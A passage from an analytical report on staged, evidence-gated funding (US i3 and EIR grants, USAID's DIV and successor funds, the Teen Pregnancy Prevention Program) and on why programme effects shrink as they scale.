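Independent studies could still be poor, so the department also spent $25 million, less than 2% of what it spent on grants, on technical help for evaluators. Specialists helped each evaluator write a detailed plan and held calls to discuss problems, typically nine a year. Only one of the 172 grantees opted out of the calls. The help mattered most in the lowest tier, Development, where 21 applicants had proposed designs that could not have met the Clearinghouse's standards. After working with the specialists, 14 of them had designs that could. From 2015, the department gave Development applicants more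 points for proposing a rigorous evaluation.

In the two upper tiers, 14 evaluations had designs that might have earned the top rating, but they received the second because of problems in carrying them out. In some, too many pupils or schools dropped out. In others, people joined after the random assignment, or the assignment broke down.

Overall, 76% of the evaluations that i3 required of every grantee met the Clearinghouse's standards, compared with 42% of the other studies the Clearinghouse had rated. This comparison somewhat favours i3, because many of the other researchers may not have been trying to meet the standards. It is also unclear how much the technical help contributed, because the department never formally evaluated it.

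### The successor loses its lowest tier

Congress replaced i3 with the Education Innovation and Research programme (EIR), which has awarded grants since 2017. EIR kept the three tiers but renamed them Early-phase, Mid-phase and Expansion. It encouraged Early-phase grantees to revise their strategies during the grant as evaluation data came in.

In September 2025 the U.S. Department of Education invited applications for the two upper tiers only. According to its *Applications for New Awards; Education Innovation and Research (EIR) Program Expansion Grants* (2025), the department did not intend to hold an Early-phase competition, although it might fund strong applicants it had turned down in the 2024 competitions. Expansion grants could reach $15 million, far below the $50 million i3's top tier had once offered. Mid-phase grants could reach $10 million, according to fundsforNGOs, a site that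 lists funding opportunities. Every project had to involve evidence-based literacy teaching, and applicants could earn up to 10 extra points if a state education agency or a tribal body would carry it out.

In December the U.S. Department of Education announced 24 EIR grants worth $256 million. Ten went to state agencies, which had previously won fewer than one grant per competition on average. Eighteen of the 24 grantees were new to EIR, which the department presented as a sign that the programme was attracting a broader group. At most six grantees, then, can have moved up from an earlier EIR grant. This doesn't show that the new grantees lacked evidence, since a state agency can expand a strategy that somebody else tested.

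Meanwhile, the government was dismantling much of the support for evaluation. The Institute of Education Sciences (IES), the department's research arm, runs the What Works Clearinghouse and commissioned the i3 study. In February 2025 the Trump administration cancelled nearly $900 million in Education Department contracts, most of them apparently from IES, according to Education Week's *Educators Reeling as Trump Takes ‘Sledgehammer’ to Education Department Contracts* (2025). One was a new $23.3 million contract to help evaluators of EIR and other grants meet the Clearinghouse's standards. It ended before the help could begin, according to IES's *What Works Clearinghouse Supporting and Analyzing Grantee Evaluations (WWC-SAGE)*.

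Projects already under way also lost help with their evaluations. HigherGov, a site that tracks federal contracts, shows that support for evaluators of the 2021 EIR grants was due to run until December 2026 but stopped in February 2025. The site also shows that support for the 2020 grants stopped at the same time, more than 10 months early. Expansion applicants still had to design evaluations that could produce strong evidence, but the department had cancelled the contracts for helping evaluators do so.

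The cuts went well beyond EIR. According to GAO's *Institute of Education Sciences* (1 December 2026), IES lost 170 of its 192 staff, and the department terminated 108 IES contracts without consulting the institute's acting director. IES later rehired some of the staff for their skills, and the department reinstated some contracts. GAO concluded that the department had not understood what staff IES needed, and that IES still had no strategic plan.

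The administration defended the staff cuts on grounds of efficiency and accountability. Critics replied that the cancelled work was how the government could find out which programmes deserved funding. A representative of one research organisation made this argument in Chalkbeat's *Crucial research halted as DOGE abruptly terminates Education Department contracts* (2025), adding that several of the contracts had been close to completion. Cancelling a study that is nearly finished saves little, because most of the money has already been spent.

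Reform is easier to justify than abrupt cancellation. Sawchuk and Stone (2026) reported that an adviser's review of IES called for a thorough overhaul to make its work leaner, more relevant and timelier. i3 supports the complaint about speed. The final study of the programme appeared in February 2024, more than seven years after the last awards and too late to help anyone choosing a reading programme in 2017.

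Funding for research has partly recovered. The administration asked for $261 million for IES in fiscal year 2026, about a third of its previous budget (U.S. Department of Education, *FY 2026 Congressional Justification*). Congress provided roughly $790 million, almost the same as before (IHEP, *Lawmakers maintain support for Institute of Education Sciences in latest federal funding*, 2026). In August 2026 IES announced its first research grant competition in more than 15 months, but it was still unclear what would happen to some $224 million from fiscal year 2025 (Sawchuk and Lieberman, *After Months of Standstill, Ed. Dept. Announces New Federal Research Funding*, 2026). Lieberman (2026), in *Trump's Ed. Dept. Is Still Disrupting Grants*, found that abrupt cancellations of the department's competitive grants had slowed, but its procedures were producing fewer new grants.

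The department left out the lowest tier, Development, saying that Mid-phase and Expansion grants let it support proven approaches and speed up their adoption. The i3 record partly supports this reasoning. Upper-tier grants were about three times as likely to succeed as Development grants, and they reached more pupils during the evaluation. But they averaged about $18 million, against $3.4 million for Development. Dividing those averages by the success rates gives roughly $37 million in grants per success in the upper tiers and $22 million in the lowest, though the successes aren't equivalent because the Development results were often less rigorous. Development grants produced 15 of i3's 39 successes with about 27% of the money.

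Most strategies funded at the Development tier did not show a benefit, and the government learned this for a few million dollars each instead of tens of millions. If applicants with new ideas can apply only to the upper tiers, they have to find money for a first study elsewhere or present thin evidence as if it were stronger. They also lose the chance to revise a strategy when it is easiest to change, before other schools have adopted it and a larger evaluation requires it to stay fixed.

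IES's own research grants, which Goodson and colleagues mention as covering similar topics, were an alternative source of money, but they became scarce at the same time. The American Educational Research Association's *IES Resumes Research Grant Competitions for FY 2027* (2026) reports that IES closed several 2025 competitions without making awards, including its main research programme, and held no new research or training competitions in fiscal year 2026. Foundations and states can still pay for early studies.

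The upper tiers can continue for some time without new Early-phase grants because they can draw on ideas tested years ago. If an early project takes about five years to produce a result, as many i3 projects did, an idea that went unfunded in 2025 would otherwise have been ready for a Mid-phase application around 2030 and an Expansion application around 2035. One missed round would leave a small gap at each point. If the department stopped holding Early-phase competitions altogether, it would eventually have few new strategies to expand except those that other funders had tested.

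## How do staged funds in development aid work, and do they pay off?

The US Agency for International Development (USAID) started a tiered fund called Development Innovation Ventures (DIV) in 2010, the year the Education Department made its first i3 grants. DIV looked for cheap ways to improve the lives of poor people abroad. It took applications on any subject from charities, companies and universities, and its early grants went to projects including reading glasses, solar power and election monitoring. USAID (2022) counted 11,762 applications and 252 awards worth $172 million, or about one award for every 47 applications.

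DIV closed in early 2025, when the Trump administration dismantled USAID. A stop-work order on 24 January put more than 100 active awards at risk, as Cheney (2026) reported in *New fund revives USAID’s ‘discovery engine’ outside of government*. Private donors then supported roughly 70% of the portfolio. In February 2026, some of DIV's former leaders relaunched it as an independent nonprofit, the DIV Fund, with $48 million. According to the DIV Fund's *New $48M Fund Launches to Advance Cost-Effective Global Development Solutions* (2026), $20 million of this was an emergency round for projects that had lost their USAID grants, and the other $28 million is for the next four years, or $7 million a year. The fund hopes to give out $25 million a year, which is a little more than half of DIV's old budget according to the Associated Press' *A Division of USAID Relaunches as a Nonprofit* (2026). It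 still has to raise most of that money.

### What each tier requires

The DIV Fund calls its tiers "stages". What an applicant has to show depends on the tier and on who will eventually pay for the product. The table summarises the rules in the DIV Fund's *Request For Proposals*.

| Tier | Usual ceiling | If governments or donors will pay | If customers will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, piloting | $200,000 | A convincing account of how the idea would help; no causal evidence | The same, with a plan to test demand |
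| Stage 2, testing | $500,000 | A successful pilot, and a plan for a rigorous study of impact if none exists | A successful pilot, and a strong case that revenue can cover all costs at scale |
| Stage 3, moving to scale | $1.5 million | Rigorous causal evidence, and a case that the product is cost-effective at scale | Demonstrated market viability |

Causal evidence means a randomised trial or a very good quasi-experiment. Applicants can start at any tier if they already meet the requirements of the tiers below it. A pilot typically involves hundreds or thousands of people, and "scale" usually means reaching at least a million over ten years.

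A Stage 3 grant pays for a product's move to a government, company or customer base that will cover the cost from then on. It can't pay for reaching a million people, since $1.5 million would be only $1.50 per person. When DIV was part of USAID, its Stage 3 awards could approach $15 million, so the new fund has even less direct control over how far a product spreads and depends more on other people trusting its judgement.

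Within each tier, the fund favours proposals with the highest expected social return. It gives the example of a programme that costs $3 a person and brings each person $5 in benefits. The total gain is small in a pilot, but if a national government extended the programme to 100 million people, the net gain would be $200 million a year. A grant that raised the chance of this by one percentage point would be worth $2 million a year in expectation, more than the largest grant the fund normally makes. Potential reach therefore matters a great deal. It is also the hardest part to estimate, because a trial can measure the $5 benefit, but the chance that a government will adopt the programme is mostly a matter of judgement.

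### When sales replace a trial

Funders have good reasons to require less evidence for a commercial product. Someone who spends scarce money on a solar lamp, and later buys another, has probably found it useful. Sales also show whether people find a product acceptable, which trials often do not. Kathryn Oliver, who studies how evidence informs policy, told the Associated Press that randomised trials are the best way to find out whether something works better than usual treatment, but not whether people find it acceptable.

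Still, sales show only that people want a product at its price. In his 2023 slides *Innovation, Experimentation, and Economics*, Kremer, the economist who co-founded DIV, gives alcohol and cigarettes as examples of profitable products that harm society. Buyers can also misjudge a product whose effects they can't see. A family can tell whether a water filter is easy to use, but not whether it removes the bacteria that make children ill. Sales are even weaker evidence of safety, because a harm that is rare, delayed or suffered by someone else will put off few buyers.

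Sales can also understate a product's value. In *Economics and Innovation* (2024), Kremer estimates that better monsoon forecasts could bring Indian farmers more than $3 billion over five years, perhaps 100 times their cost. But farmers who subscribe to a forecast can pass it on to their neighbours, so a company selling forecasts would collect only a small part of that value. A fund that judged products only by revenue would miss products like these forecasts.

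The DIV Fund deals with some of these problems by asking who benefits. If factory owners buy a system to prevent injuries, their purchases don't show that workers are safer, so the applicant has to produce rigorous evidence on injury rates. The fund also describes a clean cookstove that costs $50, of which customers pay $40 and a subsidy covers $10. The applicant would have to show that customers will pay the $40 and that each stove brings at least $10 in benefits to other people, such as lower carbon emissions. Showing those benefits requires evidence that buyers use the stove.

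When the buyer is also the main beneficiary, though, a product can reach Stage 3 without any causal study of whether it improves lives. The fund asks instead for data on use and a plausible argument based on existing research. That may be a reasonable standard for awarding a small grant, but it would be a poor one for deciding whether a medicine is safe to sell.

### The 17-to-1 estimate

Kremer, Sasha Gallant, Olga Rostapshova and Milan Thomas studied the 41 innovations that DIV funded in its first two years or so. They added up the benefits of five successful innovations and compared the total with the cost of all 41. Valuing every innovation was impractical because many had no good data on impact and some, such as election monitoring, had benefits that are hard to express in dollars. Kremer gives discounted net benefits of $281 million through 2019 and a portfolio cost of $16 million including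 administration, both in 2010 dollars, for a ratio of at least 17 to 1.

For reading glasses, for example, Kremer and colleagues started from a study which found that tea pickers with presbyopia, the loss of near vision that comes with age, became 22% more productive when they wore glasses. They assumed half that gain and applied it to the 6.8 million pairs distributed in 43 countries. DIV had supplied $430,000, or 5% of the money invested in developing the idea, so they credited it with 5% of the net benefits, or $31.8 million. This implies total net benefits of about $636 million, or $94 a pair.

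Another of the five was a set of road safety stickers for Kenyan minibuses, which had cut accidents by 25% in a trial. DIV paid 28% of the development costs and got credit for $2.6 million in benefits. Together, the glasses and stickers produced benefits worth about twice the cost of the whole portfolio. The remaining $247 million or so came from water treatment dispensers, software for community health workers and digital attendance monitoring, so the figure of 17 depends mainly on those three.

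Kremer and colleagues call the ratio a lower bound because they count all the costs but only some of the benefits. Nine of the 41 innovations had reached more than a million people, but the researchers could estimate the value of only five. They counted no benefits from the other 36, and none after 2019 from any innovation. Unless those 36 did more harm than good overall, including their effects could only raise the ratio.

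The bound depends on the benefit estimates for the five being right. Most people who received glasses presumably do work other than picking tea, and halving the measured gain is a sensible precaution but still a guess. One difficulty Kremer lists is the lack of credible impact studies on the version that spread.

A bigger gap is that the estimate doesn't show what would have happened without DIV, and Kremer acknowledges that the method "does not get at counterfactual". Crediting DIV with 5% of the benefits because it paid 5% of the development costs avoids double-counting when several funders make the same calculation. But DIV's true contribution was far larger than 5% if the glasses would have failed without its money, and could have been close to zero if another donor would have paid instead.

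The evidence is mixed on whether DIV's projects would have found funding without it. Maisha Meds, which makes software for pharmacies in East Africa, had relied on small grants before DIV awarded it $1.5 million in 2019. Its chief executive told Cheney that a Gates Foundation officer had said the foundation would be prepared to follow if DIV supported the project. DIV's decision probably brought in more money, although the foundation's interest suggests that Maisha Meds might eventually have found another backer. Other donors rescued most of DIV's portfolio in 2025, which shows that they will pay for such projects, but they chose from a list that former DIV staff had vetted. Duflo and Kremer (2023) argue that DIV's investments were additional because the private sector would not have made them. That is plausible for many of the projects, but the 17-to-1 calculation doesn't test it.

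The portfolio would have lost money only if DIV's real contribution were less than about 6% of the $281 million. DIV therefore seems likely to have paid off, but the figure of 17 is much less certain.

The people who made the estimate also had ties to DIV. Kremer disclosed that he was its scientific director and had helped develop some of the innovations. Gallant led DIV at USAID and now runs the DIV Fund. These ties don't make the estimate wrong, and many of the choices behind it were cautious, but an outside team might have chosen differently.

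The estimate has also grown. In 2019, Devex's *Measuring impact may never be as straightforward as measuring financial returns* gave Kremer's figure as at least $3 for every dollar. A later version of the work raised it to $5. The increase to $17 came from updated impact estimates and a wider range of benefits, according to *The Case for Evidence-Based Innovation and Implications for USAID (and Beyond)*, from the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington. The fund now claims $39. Its home page, *Testing bright ideas*, labels this an "updated estimate" and refers readers to an analysis of an earlier subset of the portfolio. Some growth is natural because benefits continue after the costs end. But the fund gives no method with the new figure, so readers can't tell how much of the increase comes from more users and how much from new assumptions.

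### Which awards reached a million people?

If the gates worked well, awards in the higher tiers should have succeeded more often. The table gives Kremer's figures for the early portfolio, where success means reaching more than a million people.

| Tier | Awards | Total value | Share that passed a million people | People reached per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 24 | $2.4 million | 17% | 8.3 |
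| Stage 2 | 18 | $9.6 million | 25% | 8.1 |
| Stage 3 | 1 | $7.4 million | 100% | 0.3 |

Kremer's slide lists 3.3 people per dollar for Stage 3, but the correct figure is about 0.3 (2.2 million people for $7.4 million). The row is weak evidence about Stage 3 because it covers only one award.

The difference between pilots and Stage 2 awards was not statistically significant. With so few awards, only a difference of about 25 percentage points or more would have been significant, so the gates may have helped more than these figures can show. The gap between tiers was much clearer in i3, but i3 measured benefits to pupils, while DIV's measure counts people reached, whether or not they were better off. The million-person threshold is also somewhat arbitrary, as Kremer and colleagues noted.

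DIV's pilots reached as many people per dollar as its Stage 2 awards. Some of the credit belongs to those who funded the pilots' later growth, but the result is still a reason to be wary of dropping the lowest tier, which the Education Department did in 2025.

Earlier evidence predicted an innovation's reach better than its funding tier did. Kremer reports that 63% of innovations that already had a randomised trial behind them reached more than a million people, compared with 12% of the others. If these percentages refer to the early portfolio, they correspond to 5 of 8 innovations and 4 of 33. The gap is large even for such small numbers, but the trials may not have caused it. Researchers probably prefer to test ideas that are already cheap, well run and attractive to governments, and those would spread more often anyway.

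Good results didn't guarantee a larger programme within USAID either. DIV received about 0.1% of the agency's budget in 2021, and critics in its early years said the rest of the agency seldom adopted its successes. DIV later used a $45 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a private funder, to move proven ideas into USAID's main programmes, but the closure cut this work short.

### Two similar funds

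The Global Innovation Fund, which the US, British and other governments support, and France's Fund for Innovation in Development (FID) both use versions of DIV's method. The table compares the ceilings, using information from the Global Innovation Fund's *Frequently asked questions* and from *The Fund for Innovation in Development*, by the French development agency, AFD.

| Fund | Pilot | Test | Scale |
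|---|---|---|---|
| DIV Fund | $200,000 | $500,000 | $1.5 million |
| Global Innovation Fund | $230,000 | $2.3 million | $15 million |
| FID | €200,000 | €1.5 million | €4 million |

The Global Innovation Fund makes loans and buys shares as well as giving grants. Like the DIV Fund, it usually wants rigorous testing, often a randomised trial, when public money will pay for expansion, and it accepts evidence of commercial viability for products that customers will buy.

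The Global Innovation Fund has also applied Kremer's method to itself. Its *Social Rate of Return* (2023) compares the benefits of five fast-growing innovations with the cost of all 38 in its early portfolio and finds a return of at least 5 to 1. The result depends heavily on how the fund divided the credit, and the paper acknowledges that there is "no unique, correct way to allocate credit". The fund claimed 65% of the benefits of Development Media International, which promotes family planning on the radio, but 10% of the benefits of One Acre Fund, which serves small farmers. If it had used 10% for both, the total credited to the fund would have fallen from $582 million to about $292 million.

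The Fund for Innovation in Development (FID), launched in 2021, added grants at both ends of the process: up to €50,000 to help applicants prepare a pilot or an evaluation, and up to €500,000 to help governments bring proven ideas into public policy. In an interview with Research Professional News, *The lowdown on an international funder with lofty ambitions*, FID said that almost 70% of its applications had been for preparation grants or pilots. Applications rose by 80% in 2025, after DIV closed, but FID has stopped taking applications for preparation grants until 2027.

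### When a failure costs more than the grant

All three funds expect many of their projects to fail. The Center for Global Development advises any future government fund to treat the risk of failure on a single investment as "a feature, not a bug". This is sound advice when a failure costs only the grant. The 36 innovations that Kremer and colleagues left out of their estimate of benefits together cost less than $16 million, and the benefits of the five they counted were many times that amount.

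A funder in this position should fund long shots. Suppose a project has a 5% chance of producing $100 million in benefits and otherwise does nothing. Its expected benefit is $5 million, so a $1 million grant is a good use of money even though it will probably achieve nothing. But if each failure would also do $20 million of damage to other people, the expected result is a loss of $14 million before counting the grant. Spreading money over more projects of this kind would increase the expected loss.

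A tuberculosis programme that gave patients the wrong drugs could leave them with resistant infections that spread to people outside the programme. The funder might not notice this harm, because its accounts would still show only a lost grant of $1 million. A 17-to-1 calculation that counted such a project as zero would no longer be a lower bound.

Commercial investors face the same temptation, because they share the profits when a company succeeds and usually lose only their stake when it fails. If an AI model helps criminals break into hospitals, the hospitals and their patients suffer most of the harm, and gains from the developer's other products don't compensate them. Protecting outsiders is therefore a job for a regulator, which should hold each product to a standard regardless of how well the rest of the portfolio is doing.

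## Do results from small trials hold when a programme grows?

Programmes often work less well once they grow than they did in the trials that persuaded funders to expand them. Researchers call this loss the "voltage effect". Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind (2019), in *The Science of Using Science*, sort the causes into three groups: the original result was partly luck, the people in the trial were unusual, or the situation changed as the programme grew.

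### Why effects shrink

A funder who picks the programme with the best trial result tends to pick one whose estimate was raised by luck. Suppose 20 teams each test a different reading programme. Every programme raises scores by 0.10 standard deviations, and each team's estimate has a standard error of 0.10. No single estimate is biased, but the highest of the 20 will average about 0.29, so a funder who picks that programme will expect nearly three times the benefit it gets. With only five teams, the highest estimate would average about 0.22. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues find the same pattern in their model, where competition among researchers increases the later shortfall, at least in the short run.

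They recommend repeating a study until there is at least a 95% probability that the programme works, and only then expanding it. In the earlier example, where 15 of 100 ideas work, one successful trial raised the probability to 85%. A second independent success would raise it above 99%. Repetition can also show cheaply that an early result was misleading. Collaborative Strategic Reading, a method of teaching comprehension, had promising early results, but replications in five districts in Oklahoma and Texas found no discernible effect overall.

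The people in a trial can differ from those who join as the programme grows. Early studies that targeted adolescent women found that fortified salt reduced anaemia, but a later study of a broader population found no effect. Researchers have a reason to choose people who will benefit most, because journals prefer large effects. Even researchers who ignore that preference may end up with such a group, because people who expect to gain a lot will take part for less money.

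Delivery tends to weaken as well. When Head Start, the US programme for young children from poor families, expanded its home visits, the visits to at-risk families involved more distractions and less time on activities with the child. In Tennessee, a trial had found that pupils learned more in small classes, so the state gave its poorest districts money to shrink theirs. Test scores did not improve, but average class size had fallen only from 26 to 25, which was too small a change to show whether small classes would have helped.

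When California reduced class sizes across the whole state, it had to hire so many teachers at once that more of them had neither experience nor full certification. This offset part of the benefit of smaller classes, especially in schools with many poor and minority pupils. The problem wouldn't arise in a trial in a few dozen schools, which needs too few teachers to affect the supply. Market-wide effects can also be favourable. One programme for improving behaviour in schools became cheaper per school as states built up their own trainers. For this reason, Al-Ubaydli and colleagues would judge a larger programme by its benefits relative to its costs, not by the size of its effect alone.

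### The same contract under two employers

Political reaction is harder to study, because opponents may ignore a small pilot and organise only against a national programme. Kenya provides unusually good evidence. Trials in several countries had found that pupils learned more when schools hired extra teachers on short contracts. These teachers cost much less than civil-service teachers, and schools could choose not to renew the contracts of bad ones. In 2009 the Kenyan government announced that it would pay for contract teachers. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial run during the national expansion.

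Researchers chose 192 government primary schools, 24 in each of Kenya's eight provinces, and divided them by lottery into three groups of 64. One group received no extra teacher. The Ministry of Education ran the contract teacher programme in the second group, and the Kenyan branch of World Vision, an international charity, ran it in the third, with identical contracts. Test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations in the World Vision group, but the effect was close to zero in the ministry's group.

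Both groups contained the same number of schools, so programme size cannot explain the difference. Measurable differences between the teachers explained little of it. Bold and colleagues tentatively offer two explanations. One is weak administration. Teachers working for the ministry waited longer for their pay, and pupils gained less where the delays were longer. The ministry also made fewer monitoring visits, although the number of visits did not clearly predict results.

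The other explanation is the reaction of the national teachers' union. The government planned to hire 18,000 contract teachers, and the union responded by demanding permanent jobs and union wages for everyone hired. Its agreements did not formally cover the teachers in the trial, but those working for the ministry now had some reason to expect a secure job however well they taught, which would have weakened their incentive to teach well. World Vision's teachers worked through the same controversy, and Bold and colleagues found no such effect among them.

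Under political pressure from outside the ministry, the government hired the 18,000 teachers in October 2010, four months after the trial began and a year before it ended. Their two-year contracts could not be renewed, however well they taught. The trial had also compared different salaries and kinds of oversight. The largest gains, about 0.4 standard deviations, came where teachers earned the higher salary and parents' committees were trained to supervise them. Only 16 schools had this combination, so the figure is imprecise, but the design was promising and the government did not adopt it.

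Charities could not realistically have run the national programme instead. World Vision worked in only a small fraction of Kenya's districts, and foreign aid that reached primary education through charities came to about $4 million a year, against a ministry budget of $731 million. Governments can successfully expand what charities have tested, as they did with large deworming campaigns, and Bold and colleagues do not conclude otherwise. *From Proof of Concept to Scalable Policies* (Banerjee, Banerji and colleagues, 2016) describes a longer process, which ended with two versions of a teaching programme that raised children's learning in government schools.

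### Five projects at the Global Innovation Fund

*A review of five GIF investments focused on Randomised Control Trials* (2024) covers some of the Global Innovation Fund's earliest projects centred on such trials. The fund wrote it, drawing on a review by outside consultants.

| Project | Net spending by the fund | Result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small payments to parents for vaccinating children, Pakistan | $0.86 million | Payments raised vaccination cost-effectively | A private donor gave $27.7 million; over 900,000 children enrolled by October 2023 |
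| Letting Filipino migrants label the purpose of money they send home | $1.6 million | No increase in money sent, and no change in how families spent it | No expansion |
| Travel subsidies for farm workers, Bangladesh (No Lean Season) | $2.0 million | No increase in migration | The charity closed the programme |
| Fortified rice, India | $0.53 million | The trial never took place | The government started its own pilot |
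| Lessons on HIV risk for girls, Botswana | $0.36 million | Ambiguous at first; a later paper found fewer pregnancies | The grantee changed the programme and expanded it |

Three of these projects followed up a successful earlier experiment: the labelled payments, the travel subsidies and the Botswana lessons. None of the three clearly repeated the success at first.

No Lean Season had the best earlier record. Through it, the charity Evidence Action offered poor workers a grant or an interest-free loan to travel for work when farm work was scarce. Smaller trials between 2008 and 2014 had found that migrants' families ate 550 to 700 more calories per person per day, and that some workers kept migrating in later years without the subsidy. But when Evidence Action tested a larger version in 2017, the offer did not have the hoped-for effect on migration. A later analysis found that the subsidies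 had mainly reached people who would have migrated anyway. This can happen if, for example, field staff with many loans to hand out start with the people who are easiest to persuade.

Evidence Action suspected that the problem was delivery, and planned to fix it and run another trial. But in 2019, four underage migrants died in an accident. Later that year the charity learned of bribery allegations against the local organisation delivering the programme, and it closed No Lean Season instead of looking for a new partner. The programme had made more than 130,000 loans. The Global Innovation Fund got back about $460,000, but nobody found out whether a better-run version would have worked. A programme's harms can also grow with it. The four migrants died even though the fund's reviewers had raised concerns about migrants' safety before it approved the grant and Evidence Action already had procedures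 to prevent underage migration.

The Botswana project shows that a gate can also stop a programme too soon. A trial in Kenya had found that a one-hour talk about the higher risk of catching HIV from older men reduced girls' pregnancies by 28%. The charity Young 1ove ran a version in Botswana, led by either teachers or young people. Pregnancy turned out to be rarer than the planners had assumed, and the "sugar daddies" were younger. An effect is also harder to detect when pregnancies are rarer. A 28% reduction prevents 28 pregnancies per 1,000 girls if the initial rate is 10%, but only about eight if it is 3%.

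The first analysis was ambiguous, and the fund did not support a second year, although it had originally expected to continue whatever the trial found. A later published paper reported that the lessons reduced pregnancy, but that result deserves some caution because the first analysis was ambiguous. Still, the fund acknowledges a tension between dropping unpromising projects and letting innovators learn from failure.

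The consultants thought it unwise to develop a product and test its impact in the same project. The fund disagreed, and its record supports both views. The rice project never solved its problems with manufacturing and distribution, so its impact could not be tested. But the Pakistani trial compared several amounts and schedules of payment, and the results showed the government and donors which version to expand.

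### The Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program

The US Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program tested far more programmes this way, and its results started a dispute that continues. Congress created it in the 2010 budget and has given it about $100 million a year. Up to 10% of that goes to training, evaluation and other support. Of the rest, the law reserves 75% for Tier 1, which pays organisations to repeat models that rigorous studies have found effective, and 25% for Tier 2, which develops and tests new ones.

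The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave applicants a list of approved programme models, which began with 28 based on research going back to 1989. The Congressional Research Service's *Adolescent Pregnancy* (2024) explains that HHS looked for sound studies with a statistically significant benefit on at least one of five outcomes: sexual activity, number of partners, contraceptive use, infections and pregnancy. If those outcomes were independent, a model with no effect that was tested on all five would have about a 12% chance of showing a benefit on at least one. The chance would be higher if researchers also measured each outcome at several dates.

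Between 2010 and 2015, the programme funded 102 grantees, reached nearly half a million young people and paid for 41 evaluations, about 90% of them randomised trials. According to the Congressional Research Service, 12 of the evaluations found at least one benefit, 16 found none and 13 were inconclusive, often because too many participants dropped out or because the two groups received services that were too similar.

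The Office of Population Affairs' *About the OPA TPP Program* divides the 12 successes into four replications and eight new programmes. That is a success rate of 21% for the 19 evaluations in Tier 1, which covered models with earlier evidence, and 36% for the 22 in Tier 2, which covered new ones. *Innovation to Impact*, a later overview, counts only 19 evaluations of new approaches, which would raise the Tier 2 rate to 42%. A gap of this size could easily be due to chance. But if the list of 28 had identified good models, Tier 1 should have done clearly better than Tier 2, as the upper tiers did in i3.

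The Office of Population Affairs' *Fiscal Years (FY) 2010-2014 TPP Grantee Evaluations* lists seven separate replications of the Teen Outreach Program, a Tier 1 model, in places from Seattle to Florida. Researchers combined them into two studies with more than 20,000 participants and found no benefit on any of the seven main outcomes. Poor staff or unusual pupils are a much less convincing explanation for disappointing results from seven replications than from one.

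Straight Talk on Evidence, a website that checks claims about social programmes, blames HHS's entry standard. It found that only four (17%) of the 24 models with usable evaluations reduced pregnancy. The share was 13% among the "evidence-based" models and 19% among the new ones. Only one of the four results was statistically significant at the usual level, so even this count is generous. In that trial, 21% of teenage mothers in the programme became pregnant again, compared with 39% in the control group.

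Straight Talk predicted disappointing results in 2010, before the evaluations began, noting that only two of the 28 listed models had strong evidence of a lasting effect on pregnancy. Most of the others had short-term effects on behaviour, such as condom use, and such effects often fail to reduce pregnancies. HHS funded neither of these two models in its original form. It funded a version of one, the Carrera programme, that started at about age 11 instead of 14 and put less emphasis on long-acting contraception, which had apparently driven the original effect. A trial of the Carrera programme in Chicago found no benefit on any of six outcomes.

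*The Failure of the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* (Muhlhausen, 2017), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, reviewed 13 randomised trials of Tier 1 models. Of their 69 main outcomes, five showed a benefit, 63 showed no significant effect and one showed harm. Four of the five benefits came from a single study in Louisville. Muhlhausen blames the whole approach. He argues that a programme often depends on local conditions or an unusually good instructor, so success in one place is weak evidence that it will work elsewhere, and that the federal government is bad at replicating programmes. He concludes that Congress should end the funding.

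Muhlhausen also criticises the entry standard. HHS gave its highest quality rating to three randomised trials of a model called Becoming a Responsible Teen. Two of the three found it ineffective, but HHS still listed it as "evidence-based". Many of the models may never have worked, which makes it hard to blame replication in general. In i3, which required better evidence for its large grants, about half of the upper-tier strategies succeeded when researchers tested them again. Education outcomes may be easier to change than pregnancy rates, so the comparison is not exact, but it favours Straight Talk's explanation.

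Straight Talk recommends that HHS reserve its largest grants for models with strong evidence on pregnancy itself. That would have been difficult in 2010, when HHS had at least $74 million a year to spend on Tier 1 and only two models on the list would have qualified. Because Congress had fixed the split between the tiers in advance, HHS had to choose between setting a low standard and giving a great deal of money to very few models. A more flexible law could have let HHS keep most of the money in Tier 2 until more models qualified for Tier 1.

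Defenders reply that finding out what doesn't work is part of the purpose. HHS says the studies show where, when and with whom a programme is most effective. The replications deliberately tried models on new groups or in new settings. Power to Decide's *The Teen Pregnancy Prevention (TPP) Program 101* (2026), a brief from a group that campaigns for the programme, credits the programme and its parent office with adding evidence for 28 effective models over 16 years. Some of those models may count as effective only because of the same lenient standard.

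Power to Decide also cites a 2022 study which found that the funding reduced county teen birth rates by more than 3%. This is better evidence than the national fall in teen births, which, as Muhlhausen points out, had begun decades before the programme. But the study is a quasi-experiment, and its result implies large effects on the participants. If a programme reached one in five of a county's teenagers, their birth rate would have to fall by about 15% to lower the county's by 3%, unless they also influenced their friends. Most of the trials were too small to detect a fall of that size, so the county study and the disappointing trials could both be right.

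Later decisions about the programme have had little to do with this evidence. In 2017, HHS told all 84 grantees of the second round that their five-year projects would end two years early, and in the main cases courts ruled for the grantees who sued. In June 2026, according to Power to Decide, HHS terminated 53 grants, most of them for supposedly "normalizing sexual activity for minors", although it had reviewed every grantee's materials the year before. An organisation that expects to lose its grant for reasons unrelated to its results has less to gain from a rigorous evaluation.

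### What to test before the next expansion

A larger programme needs its own test, even if the small one did well. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues prefer a randomised trial at full scale, or a strong quasi-experiment where that isn't possible. A government that can't reach every district at once can draw lots to decide which go first, then compare them with the districts still waiting. If the programme might change wages or use up the supply of teachers, the lots should be drawn between whole regions, because neighbouring districts hire from the same pool. The Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program has moved away from requiring such tests. It required the larger Tier 1 grantees in its first round to evaluate their impact, but it told those who won grants in 2023 not to spend the money on rigorous impact evaluations.

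A test also has to use the staff, pay and supervision that the next stage will have. An early trial can use excellent staff to find out whether an idea can work, but before a government takes over a programme, somebody should test it with government staff, as Bold and colleagues did. AI evaluations have a similar weakness when they test a model under conditions its users won't have. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues advise researchers to plan backwards from the large programme and to specify which components nobody may change. They also suggest keeping the original researcher involved as the programme grows. That may protect quality, but if the results depend on one person's attention, the programme can't grow much further than that person can supervise.

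Even a realistic trial may miss a political reaction that begins only when the government announces a national plan. The Kenyan government hired 18,000 teachers at once, but it could have limited the damage by hiring in several rounds and pausing when the union objected.

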